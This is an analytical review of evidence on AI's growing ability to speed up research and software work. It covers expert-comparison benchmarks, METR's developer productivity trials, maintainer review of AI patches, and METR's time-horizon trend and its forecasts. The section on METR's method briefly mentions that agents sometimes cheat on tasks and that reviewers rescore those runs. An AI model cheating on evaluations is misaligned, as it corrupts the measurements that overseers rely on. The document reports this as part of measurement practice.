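The claim about speed comes from plotting each model's multiplier against its release date. A single exponential fitted badly, but two fitted well, with a break at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. Before the break, the multiplier doubled every 14 months; afterwards, it doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. The estimate stayed close to three months across many variations of the method, but it rests on less than a year of releases.

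The quality of the final results improved more steadily, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period with no significant break in the trend. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose eightfold while the final result improved by about 60%. A likely reason is that late improvements come slowly. If an expert gains very little in the last 20 hours, a model that is only slightly better can reach the same score in half the time. The three-month doubling therefore doesn't mean that models become twice as good at research every three months, but it matters a great deal to a company that is short of GPUs, because doubling the multiplier is like having chips that run twice as fast.

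Models also predicted the score of an experiment before anyone ran it, and their predictions improved gradually. Models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction. A logistic curve fitted to the trend reaches 90% in October 2030.

Experts still had some better habits than the models. The strongest humans first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. An AI reviewer with web access checked 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component absent from the existing literature. The human submissions had no such component either, so these tasks may not have required originality.

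TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to testing this by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Human researchers agreed with the verdict of a panel of other researchers an estimated 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time and guessing would give 50%. There is no automatic check for a good proposal, and the panel's taste could be wrong. Still, the gap between Claude and the human researchers is large for a model from the same family as one that matched experts at running the experiments.

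### From contest winner to better engineer

The optimistic argument is roughly that AI should soon surpass programmers at the easier parts of their job, because it already invents algorithms under pressure better than anyone alive. People used to think this was the hardest thing programmers did, and companies used similar puzzles to choose whom to hire.

Models do more than repeat solutions they have seen, since they have solved new problems that defeated all the finalists. But what is hard for people isn't necessarily hard for AI, and contests remove most of what makes ordinary engineering difficult for AI. The problem statement is complete, the judge gives results quickly, and there is no existing code to understand or avoid breaking. Dębiak described AtCoder's algorithm problems as very heavy on thinking and relatively easy to implement, which is close to the reverse of many engineers'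 work. Vals AI argues that the IOI tests C++ skills that apply directly to software development, while Ficek and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold outside competitive programming.

These missing difficulties are not equally important. Instant scoring seems to matter less than critics suppose, since two models achieved perfect IOI scores without it. The complete problem statement let them write their own tests. Removing part of the statement does more damage. On four TasteVal tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores and the scoring method, and Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts never attempted the harder version, so their results might have fallen as much. An older model's multiplier fell by a similar proportion, which suggests that vague goals lower models' performance without necessarily slowing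 their rate of improvement.

Contests with vague goals are rare. One was a 2025 hackathon in San Francisco, where the organisers randomly assigned 37 teams to work with or without AI and let them build whatever they liked. The Decoder reported that three teams with AI and three without reached the final, where a team with AI came first and one without came second. The models were much weaker then, and six finalists are too few to draw a firm conclusion from, but AI's advantage was less obvious than at the ICPC that year.

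Contests don't test work on large existing codebases, where maintainers may reject a change even if it passes every test. The speed-up engineers get from AI is indirect evidence of how much this matters. In September 2025, GPT-5 solved as many ICPC problems as the best human team. If hard algorithmic thinking were the main limit on engineers' speed, models of that quality should have made them several times as fast. Yet Amodei put the actual speed-up early in 2026 at only 15–20%. Within weeks, Anthropic's research staff estimated far higher gains for themselves, so either the gap between contest results and practical gains was closing quickly or one of the estimates was badly wrong.

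## AI in ordinary software projects

In early 2025, METR tested how much AI helps working engineers by letting them use it on some of their tasks, forbidding it on others and comparing the times. The developers already knew their code well, and METR found that AI made them slower, which hardly anyone had expected. Its later work suggests that AI now speeds developers up, although METR has struggled to measure by how much.

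### The trial of early 2025

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the developers had five years' experience with their project, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

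Each developer listed bug reports, feature requests and other jobs that their project needed. The jobs took two hours on average, and developers split up longer ones. They forecast how long each job would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Another developer on the project usually reviewed the finished change, and the reported time included any corrections the reviewer asked for.

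Fixing the list of tasks before the coin flip was important because AI can inflate other measures of output. Earlier field experiments found that developers with AI produced 14–51% more output, measured in lines of code or number of changes. But developers can write longer code, or split one change into three, without getting more done. In METR's trial, developers who could use AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour the work was forecast to take, even though the work took them longer.

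The trial measured the percentage change in working time:

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Across 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, the estimated slowdown with AI was 19% (S = +19%), with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI group had by chance been assigned slightly harder tasks, and the analysis corrected for that. With only 16 developers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain.

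The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. On a job that would take an hour without AI, that is like believing you finished in 48 minutes when you took 71. The outside experts whom Becker and colleagues asked were further off, with 34 economists predicting a 39% cut and 54 machine learning experts predicting 38%. They had some reason to expect a large cut, since an earlier experiment had found developers 56% faster with AI at writing a basic web server. But that task was small and self-contained, and the models' training data probably included many similar programs.

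These developers' forecasts correlated reasonably well with the actual times (0.64 with AI, 0.59 without), so they misjudged how much AI helped rather than how long tasks take in general. Using AI was optional, so a developer who could tell when it was worthwhile should have lost little time. Some may have accepted a slower pace because the work felt easier, as a few of them said.

Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best, and complained that the AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of the project. Becker and colleagues treat these explanations for the slowdown as suggestive,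 because the trial was too small to test them separately.

Even in 2025, the result applied only to experts working on large, old codebases with strict standards, who have the least to gain from an assistant that doesn't know the project. Becker and colleagues warned that developers starting a small new project, or working on unfamiliar code, might well be much faster with AI. They added that better models could reverse the result even for the developers in the trial.

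### Why the second trial probably understated the gain

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The results, published in February 2026 (METR, 2026), cover more than 800 tasks by 57 developers. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some smaller and newer.

| Trial | Developers | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
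|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The returning developers appear to have gone from a clear slowdown to a probable speed-up within a year, but six of the original 16 did not return, so the earlier and later groups differ. Both new intervals also include zero effect. The new developers gained less, which is odd because some worked on the small, young projects where AI should help most. That difference could easily be chance, since the two intervals overlap almost entirely.

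The bigger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for fear of having to do them without AI if the coin flip went that way. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

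One participant admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has one such task and nine two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 20, but if the developer left the long task out of the trial, the measured effect would be zero.

Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers often switched to a second task while an agent worked on the first, and then could not easily say how long the first had taken. METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, but that the data were only very weak evidence of how much larger.

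In an outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a 6% speed-up over the whole sample and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial gain. If developers could tell in advance which tasks AI would speed up, it would probably have helped more than average on the tasks they withheld. But 12% is modest, and the developer who gained most was only an estimated 25% faster. For AI to double developers' speed, the tasks and developers missing from the trial would have to be very different from those in it.

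The 19% slowdown is too outdated to serve as evidence about AI today, because it came from models that developers have since replaced. By February 2026, METR thought that AI probably helped developers more than it had a year earlier. The finding that people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them has held up better.

### What developers report

That error makes surveys hard to interpret, and surveys produce much larger estimates than the trials. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI.

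The survey also included questions about value, because some of the time saved may be on low-value work, such as dashboards, that people would never have done by hand. One question was how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to replace them. Median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI as without it, depending on the wording. On one of these questions, respondents estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

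The survey's figure of 1.3 for March 2025 is suspiciously close to a mistaken estimate from the first trial. Developers in that trial believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, which would make them 1.25 times as fast, but they were actually slower when timed. The two groups did different work, and value is not the same as speed, but the survey's respondents may well have been making a similar mistake. If people still overestimated the time saved by about 40 percentage points, as in 2025, a reported threefold speed-up would really be about 1.4-fold. This is only an illustration, since the error may have shrunk as people gained experience with agents.

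METR had other reasons for doubt. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually enthusiastic about AI. Its own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven respondents reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. For similar reasons, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* treats a survey of Anthropic's staff as weak evidence.

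The second trial probably understates the gain from AI because it lost many of the people and tasks that benefit most, while the survey probably overstates it because it relied on people's impressions and may have attracted enthusiasts. The typical gain in early 2026 was therefore probably between the few per cent that the trial measured and the threefold speed-up that people reported. That range is too wide to establish how fast AI is changing the work, but it makes both a continuing slowdown and a tenfold gain unlikely for the typical developer.

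### Comparing one model with another

If developers refuse to work without AI, researchers can still compare a newer model with an older one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot of this design. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, which trains an existing AI model further for a particular purpose.

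People using Fable 5 worked about 1.8 times as fast as people using Opus 4.6, matching in about 4.4 hours what the Opus users achieved in eight. Everyone used AI and had the same task, so participants could not keep the tasks best suited to AI out of the comparison.

The figure compares people using Fable 5 with people using Opus 4.6, not with people working unaided. If Opus 4.6 made no difference on this task, Fable 5 would make people 1.8 times as fast as they would be unaided. If Opus 4.6 already made them 1.5 times as fast, the total would be roughly 2.7. The pilot suggests that the benefit was still growing quickly in 2026. METR was already experimenting with Opus 4.6 in early March, according to its *Notes*, so the newer model's advantage took at most nine months to appear.

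There are two reasons not to apply the 1.8 to ordinary software work. First, if late improvements come slowly, comparing times to reach the same result can exaggerate small differences, as it can in TasteVal. Second, the task suits AI unusually well, because anyone can check a script's speed by running it. METR's *Progress Report* (June 2026) lists optimisation among the kinds of work where progress is easy to verify and agents complete projects that would take human experts days or weeks. It found agents much weaker at work that called for strategic judgment.

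### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

On most projects, someone also has to decide whether a change is good enough to keep. In open source, maintainers review each proposed change, or patch, and decide whether to merge it into the main code. Benchmarks usually use automatic tests instead. SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects, and a model gets credit if its patch passes the tests.

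METR (2026) checked how well the tests predict a maintainer's verdict. Four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches from five AI models, nearly all of which had passed the tests, and 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

They accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though each one had been good enough for the project at the time. Maintainers evidently differ in their standards, so METR used 68% as the reference rate:

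adjusted score = (share of the model's patches accepted) / 0.68

A model with 34% of its patches accepted would therefore score 50%. After this adjustment, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would still have failed review. On average, the models' adjusted acceptance scores were 24 percentage points below their adjusted benchmark scores.

The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: some did not properly fix the problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude Opus 4 passed review barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its patches failed the tests less often and were more often rejected for poor code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality, where GPT-5 was noticeably worse than the Anthropic models.

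In METR's data, AI models improved more slowly by maintainers' standards than on the tests. The gap was 9.6 percentage points a year, but the standard error was 5.5. Among only the models that were the best available when released, it fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. The study therefore shows that benchmark scores overstated the models' real usefulness, but not that this usefulness was levelling off.

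The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt and could not respond to the reviewer's comments as a human developer would. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the quality problems. But the maintainers also waived their usual requirement for tests, which helped the models. The jobs were also small, with the human patches changing about 17 lines on average. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the rejection rate for current models could be much lower.

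The study helps explain the slowdown of early 2025, when a speed-up seemed almost certain because the best models could solve 40–52% of the benchmark's issues. If half of the patches that pass the tests are unacceptable, and nobody knows in advance which half, a developer has to read all of them carefully. For someone who knows the code well, reading and repairing a bad patch can take longer than writing a good one.

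### How much faster the average developer is

None of these studies used a representative sample of developers. The first trial covered experts on mature projects, the second lost some of the heaviest AI users, and few people replied to the survey. The typical developer in late 2026 is probably faster with AI, and by more than the second trial measured, because the models have improved since then. A doubling of speed on coding tasks is plausible, but these studies don't establish it. Engineers at AI companies may already have more than doubled their speed. In a July piece summarised in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa uses the growth in Anthropic's code output to argue that coding agents alone have plausibly more than doubled what its researchers can do.

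Even doubling coding speed would shorten only the part of the week that engineers spend coding. An agent that matched the average developer on whole tasks would save far more than half the time those tasks take, because the developer would only have to describe the job and approve the result. The participant whose 20-hour tasks took two hours with AI was already close to this on some work. Neither trial can show how common such tasks are, because the first allowed only short tasks and developers tended to keep tasks like these out of the second.

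## METR's time horizon and its doubling rate

METR's productivity trials timed people working with AI. Its best-known measurement, the time horizon, is based on AI agents working alone on whole tasks, which they either pass or fail. METR has tested successive models this way since 2025, and the resulting chart is probably the most widely followed picture of AI progress.

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, private philanthropies provide most of its funding, and AI companies give it free computing credits but no money. AI companies compete over their time-horizon scores, and investors study METR's chart of those scores for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or slowing.

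### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure, which starts with how long each task takes a person. The version METR adopted in January 2026 had 228 tasks: 66 very short software tasks, 157 others, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and 5 AI research problems from a set called RE-Bench. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person 2 hours and another 8 counts as 4 hours long. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length.

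METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these workers as professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They know their field but have never seen the project, so they first have to learn what someone who works on the codebase every day already knows, such as where things are and what colleagues recently decided. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. The experienced developers in its 2025 productivity trial might finish the same task much sooner.

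Next, METR connects the model to a program that lets it use tools and adjusts the setup on a small, separate set of tasks. The resulting agent then attempts every task in the main set, usually six to eight times. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and METR rescores those. The whole process takes at least one or two weeks.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the predicted chance of success is:

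p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length. METR picks the h and β that make the model's actual pattern of passes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to tasks that resemble one another. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. Setting p to 80% gives the other horizon that METR publishes:

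80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. The fitted curve gives the model an 82% chance of succeeding at a one-hour task and a 30% chance at a 48-hour task. The curve's S-shape describes how one model's success rate varies with task length, so it can't be used to predict whether progress over time will level off.

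The horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, though it is often mistaken for the time an agent can keep working unsupervised. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person would. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

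### From seven months to under four

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, its new estimates from a larger task set suggested faster recent growth. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements again that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using a new suite of tasks, and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

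| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Released since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | Released since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 7-fold |
| January 2026 | Released since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | New task suite | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Some of the change between the rows comes from the new tasks rather than from progress in AI. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones (confidence interval 107 to 161), although the models were mostly the same. The switch lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

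The November figure lies between the two January estimates, so it doesn't confirm a further acceleration or suggest a slowdown. It does rule out seven months as the current doubling time, unless the recent tasks are badly unrepresentative.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives some independent support for the faster rate. It found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where results can be checked and companies train their models heavily. It also warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

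The same heavy training is a reason to doubt that the pace will last. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post written after the January update, estimated that growth had risen from threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold, and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it used only a small part of their computing power. Once it uses a large part, it can't grow much faster than their total computing power. The November estimate is still equivalent to tenfold growth a year, so the predicted slowdown was not yet visible, but a trend fitted to several years of models would be slow to show one.

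METR fits an exponential because that curve described the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. METR rejects a logistic trend over time because growth has shown no sign of slowing and it is impossible to estimate the ceiling from early data.

### When the tasks ran out

To locate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. By early 2026, it had too few tasks that the most capable models couldn't do. The January suite had 31 tasks that METR estimated would take a person eight hours or more, but people had completed only five of them under timed conditions. No task was longer than 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described this suite as nearly saturated.

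The problem is clear in METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, which was 12 hours with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy." The estimate was double that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but with such a wide interval, the jump could have been partly noise.

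In March 2026, METR examined how far the estimate moved under other reasonable methods of analysis.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correcting for errors in the task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
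| Leaving out public tasks and correcting for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, the model counterintuitively has a better record but a shorter 50% horizon. The standard curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so when the model fails a few, the fit flattens the whole curve. A flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, and there are few long tasks to counteract this. Without those failures, the curve is steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubles, to more than two hours.

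The effect of the public tasks comes mostly from RE-Bench. On four of its problems, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems, and METR found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. Opus 4.6 seems unusually good at optimisation problems, and a handful of tasks moved its headline time horizon by hours.

The correction for errors in task length is the least certain. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest, which inflates the best models' horizons. It estimated the correction by adding more noise and extrapolating from the effect, and could not rule out any reduction in the horizons between zero and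 60%.

These errors matter less for forecasting than they seem to. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 5 hours 20 minutes, the 12-hour estimate was too high by a little more than one doubling. At 131 days per doubling, correcting it would delay forecasts by five months. An error that affects only the newest models distorts the estimated growth rate more, especially if that rate is fitted to two years of data.

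On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing task suite. From then on, the suite could show that a new model had reached about that level, but could not reliably measure how far beyond it the model was.

The November suite adds more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Strong models are more likely to fail longer tasks, and those failures let METR put an upper limit on its time-horizon estimates again. But longer tasks are also much harder to time. One attempt at a 160-hour task occupies an expert for four working weeks, and METR would need several successful attempts to get a dependable average. By METR's own noise figures, four successes would narrow the likely error from a factor of about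 three to less than two. If METR has to rely on researchers' estimates instead, a task listed at 40 hours could easily take 10 hours or 160.

### Clean tasks and contract workers

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing from the measurements about whether AI is about to replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are so unlike real ones. Kwa and colleagues had themselves listed systematic differences between the tasks and real work: a computer scores every task, none involves working with or against anyone else, few require making good use of a limited resource, and few penalize a single mistake. Lee adds that in a real workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree afterwards about whether somebody did it well.

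METR accepts nearly all of this. It says an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate jobs, since most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no algorithm can score. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original study, and they scored substantially lower when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, told MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph", a remark Derek Thompson quotes.

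Witkin goes too far in concluding that almost nothing can be learned from the chart. Suppose messiness makes the horizon on real work ten times shorter than on METR's tasks. If that ratio stays constant, the horizon on real work grows at the same rate but lags by 3.3 doublings, which is a year at the November rate. The chart would then overstate what AI can do today but still show how fast it is improving. If the ratio grows, the chart also overstates the rate of improvement. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's internal data that the ratio is growing. The maintainers reviewed too few AI patches to settle the question.

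Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers. METR describes the workers as qualified and experienced, which partly answers the objection, but graduates of leading universities are hardly typical of the profession. A typical programmer might be slower, so METR's horizons might understate how AI compares with that programmer. The workers' lack of context has the opposite effect, because tasks take them longer than they would take the person who normally does them. Hourly contractors may also take their time, which would inflate the horizons further, though METR asks them to hurry.

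Averaging only the successful attempts also distorts METR's task times. On a hard task that most people give up on, the recorded time may come from one unusually capable person. METR lists this among the problems its March analysis did not address.

A bias that affects every task by the same percentage leaves the doubling time unchanged. If METR's workers took twice as long as the engineers whom AI might replace, every horizon would be double what it should be, and the forecast would be off by one doubling time. But a bias that grows with task length could change the trend, and METR has too few timed long tasks to rule one out. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its numbers, and says human working time is a very imperfect guide to how difficult a task is for a model.

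### Tasks that call for judgment

In its November update, METR began to address the realism problem directly by adding tasks that depend on judgment and are relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks.

In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, as METR's own staff do, and METR researchers scored the designs. Designing a good evaluation is hard because it has to measure something that matters, resist cheating, and separate strong models from weak ones, and nobody can be sure it does until they have tried it. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments, whose quality no program can determine, and did worse than people.

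The reported results for evaluation design are hard to reconcile. According to Newsroom America, METR employees considered none of the AI designs useful. Yet the same article says METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if a design can clear the bar without being useful, for instance if the bar marks competent work that METR still would not choose to run. On that reading, models improved noticeably in a year but still had not produced anything METR wanted, so the higher rating does not prove that they can now do the job.

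These ratings also have no natural unit. A horizon that goes from 4 hours to 8 has doubled, but nobody can say how many doublings separate "clearly below" from "borderline above", or "borderline above" from an evaluation that METR would adopt. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised by the models' weak results.

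The results on the two tasks are consistent with those from TASTE, where Claude Fable 5 was well behind human researchers at judging research proposals. This weakness matters a great deal for deciding what a team should build, though it may matter little for implementing other people's designs.

### Ord's half-life

An agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50% reliability is of limited use to a company that needs the work done right nearly every time. How much the horizon shrinks at higher reliability depends on how agents fail.

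In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple answer. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in each successive minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its chance of success then falls by half over every interval of a fixed length, much as a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

p = 2^(−t/h)

The 80% horizon would always be 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it. For a model with a half-life of 12 hours, the 80% horizon would be 3.9 hours and the 99% horizon 10 minutes. A 48-hour task spans four half-lives, so the model would complete it 6% of the time, compared with 30% on METR's curve.

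METR's March figures suggest that a constant failure rate is too simple for recent models. The measured 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was about a tenth of its 50% horizon, far below the 32% that Ord's rule requires. After METR's correction for errors in task length, the ratio was still only a sixth. METR also tried a Weibull curve, which the researcher Gus Hamilton had earlier fitted to the same data. It generalises Ord's rule by adding a number k:

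p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as tasks get longer if k is below 1. METR's corrected horizons from this curve, 6 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 14 minutes at 80%, imply a k of about 0.66. The Weibull curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fit about as well as METR's standard curve, so these data cannot show which of the two is right. Both curves differ greatly from a constant failure rate.

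GPT-5's results on tasks of around two hours support the same conclusion. If it had an independent 50% chance of success on every attempt, six attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail only 3% of the time. This happened on about two-thirds of the tasks, so much of what looks like bad luck is the difference between tasks that suit the model and tasks that don't. Ord's idea could still hold within each task, if some tasks had a high constant failure rate and others a low one. Such a mixture produces a falling failure rate overall, because the very long tasks on which the model still succeeds are mostly ones that suit it.

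For employers, this means agents will complete more very long tasks than a constant failure rate implies, but will also fail at more short ones. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. It expects high-reliability horizons to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, since those two trends have been very similar.

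### From a week of work to a year

The doubling times can be used to estimate when AI might complete a project that would take a person a year. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times a working week of about 40 hours, so going from week-long to year-long projects takes about 5.6 doublings (log₂ 50).

| Doubling time | From 40 hours to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 89 days | 16 months |
| 3.6 months | 20 months |
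| 131 days | 24 months |
| 7 months | 40 months |

Mythos Preview's time horizon was estimated at 16 hours in May 2026. Reaching 2,000 hours from there would take seven doublings, ending in mid-2028 at the November rate or in mid-2030 at the original rate. Mythos Preview's true horizon may already have been well above 16 hours. If it was 32 hours, these dates would come 3.6 and 7 months earlier, respectively.

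Those dates are for a 50% chance of success. If the 80% horizon stays at a tenth of the 50% horizon, as it was for Opus 4.6, it reaches 2,000 hours 3.3 doublings after the 50% horizon does, which is a year later at the fast rate and almost two years later at the slow one. With the corrected ratio of a sixth, the delays are 9 and 18 months.

AI might not need a 2,000-hour horizon to do a software engineer's job. The tasks in METR's first productivity trial took about two hours each, and an agent that reliably handled tasks up to a week long could do most of what a typical engineer does, if someone else divided up the work. But some of an engineer's work over a year can't be divided into independent two-hour tasks. METR doesn't count a set of separate one-hour problems as one long task, because many people could do them at once. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where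 each fix reveals a new problem and the next step depends on everything learned so far. Engineers who maintain a product for years do a good deal of this work, and it is the part of the job where very long horizons matter.

Using newcomers to time the tasks should matter less at these lengths. A contractor who needs a week to learn a codebase loses most of the time available for a 40-hour task but only 2% of a working year. A 2,000-hour horizon would therefore be closer to an experienced employee's ability than a 2-hour horizon is, at least on work that a computer can score.

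AI's time horizon may be much shorter in other white-collar work than in software. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, but at different levels, and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A field where the horizon is 100 times shorter than in software is 6.6 doublings behind. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is a lag of two years, close to the gap that company leaders predict between engineers and everyone else. At seven months per doubling, it is almost four years. This assumes that the horizon doubles as fast in the other field as in software, which is doubtful wherever the work depends on the kind of judgment that METR's newest tasks test.

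## The fitted curve that put the slowdown in 2025

Any date extrapolated from METR's trend assumes that the time horizon keeps doubling. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes the most explicit statistical case against that assumption. The three University of Pennsylvania researchers fitted a logistic curve to METR's measurements and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they wrote.

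### A ceiling of about three and a half hours

Ge and colleagues took METR's 50% horizon for 15 models, each the best available at release, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They then searched for the ceiling, steepness and inflection date that brought a logistic curve closest to the 15 points. METR had tried a logistic curve in its original paper and got an inflection point far in the future.

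A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so doubling the horizon on the inflection date, 6 June 2025, gives a rough estimate of the ceiling. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 (April 2025), 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 (July) and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 (August). A straight line from o3 to Grok 4 passes through about 1 hour 43 minutes on 6 June, which puts the ceiling at about 3.4 hours. If the curve were right, no AI would ever have a horizon much longer than that on METR's tasks.

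METR had already measured a longer horizon. It added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes. Later models had much longer horizons.

| Model | Date METR added it | 50% horizon | Multiple of the 3.4-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
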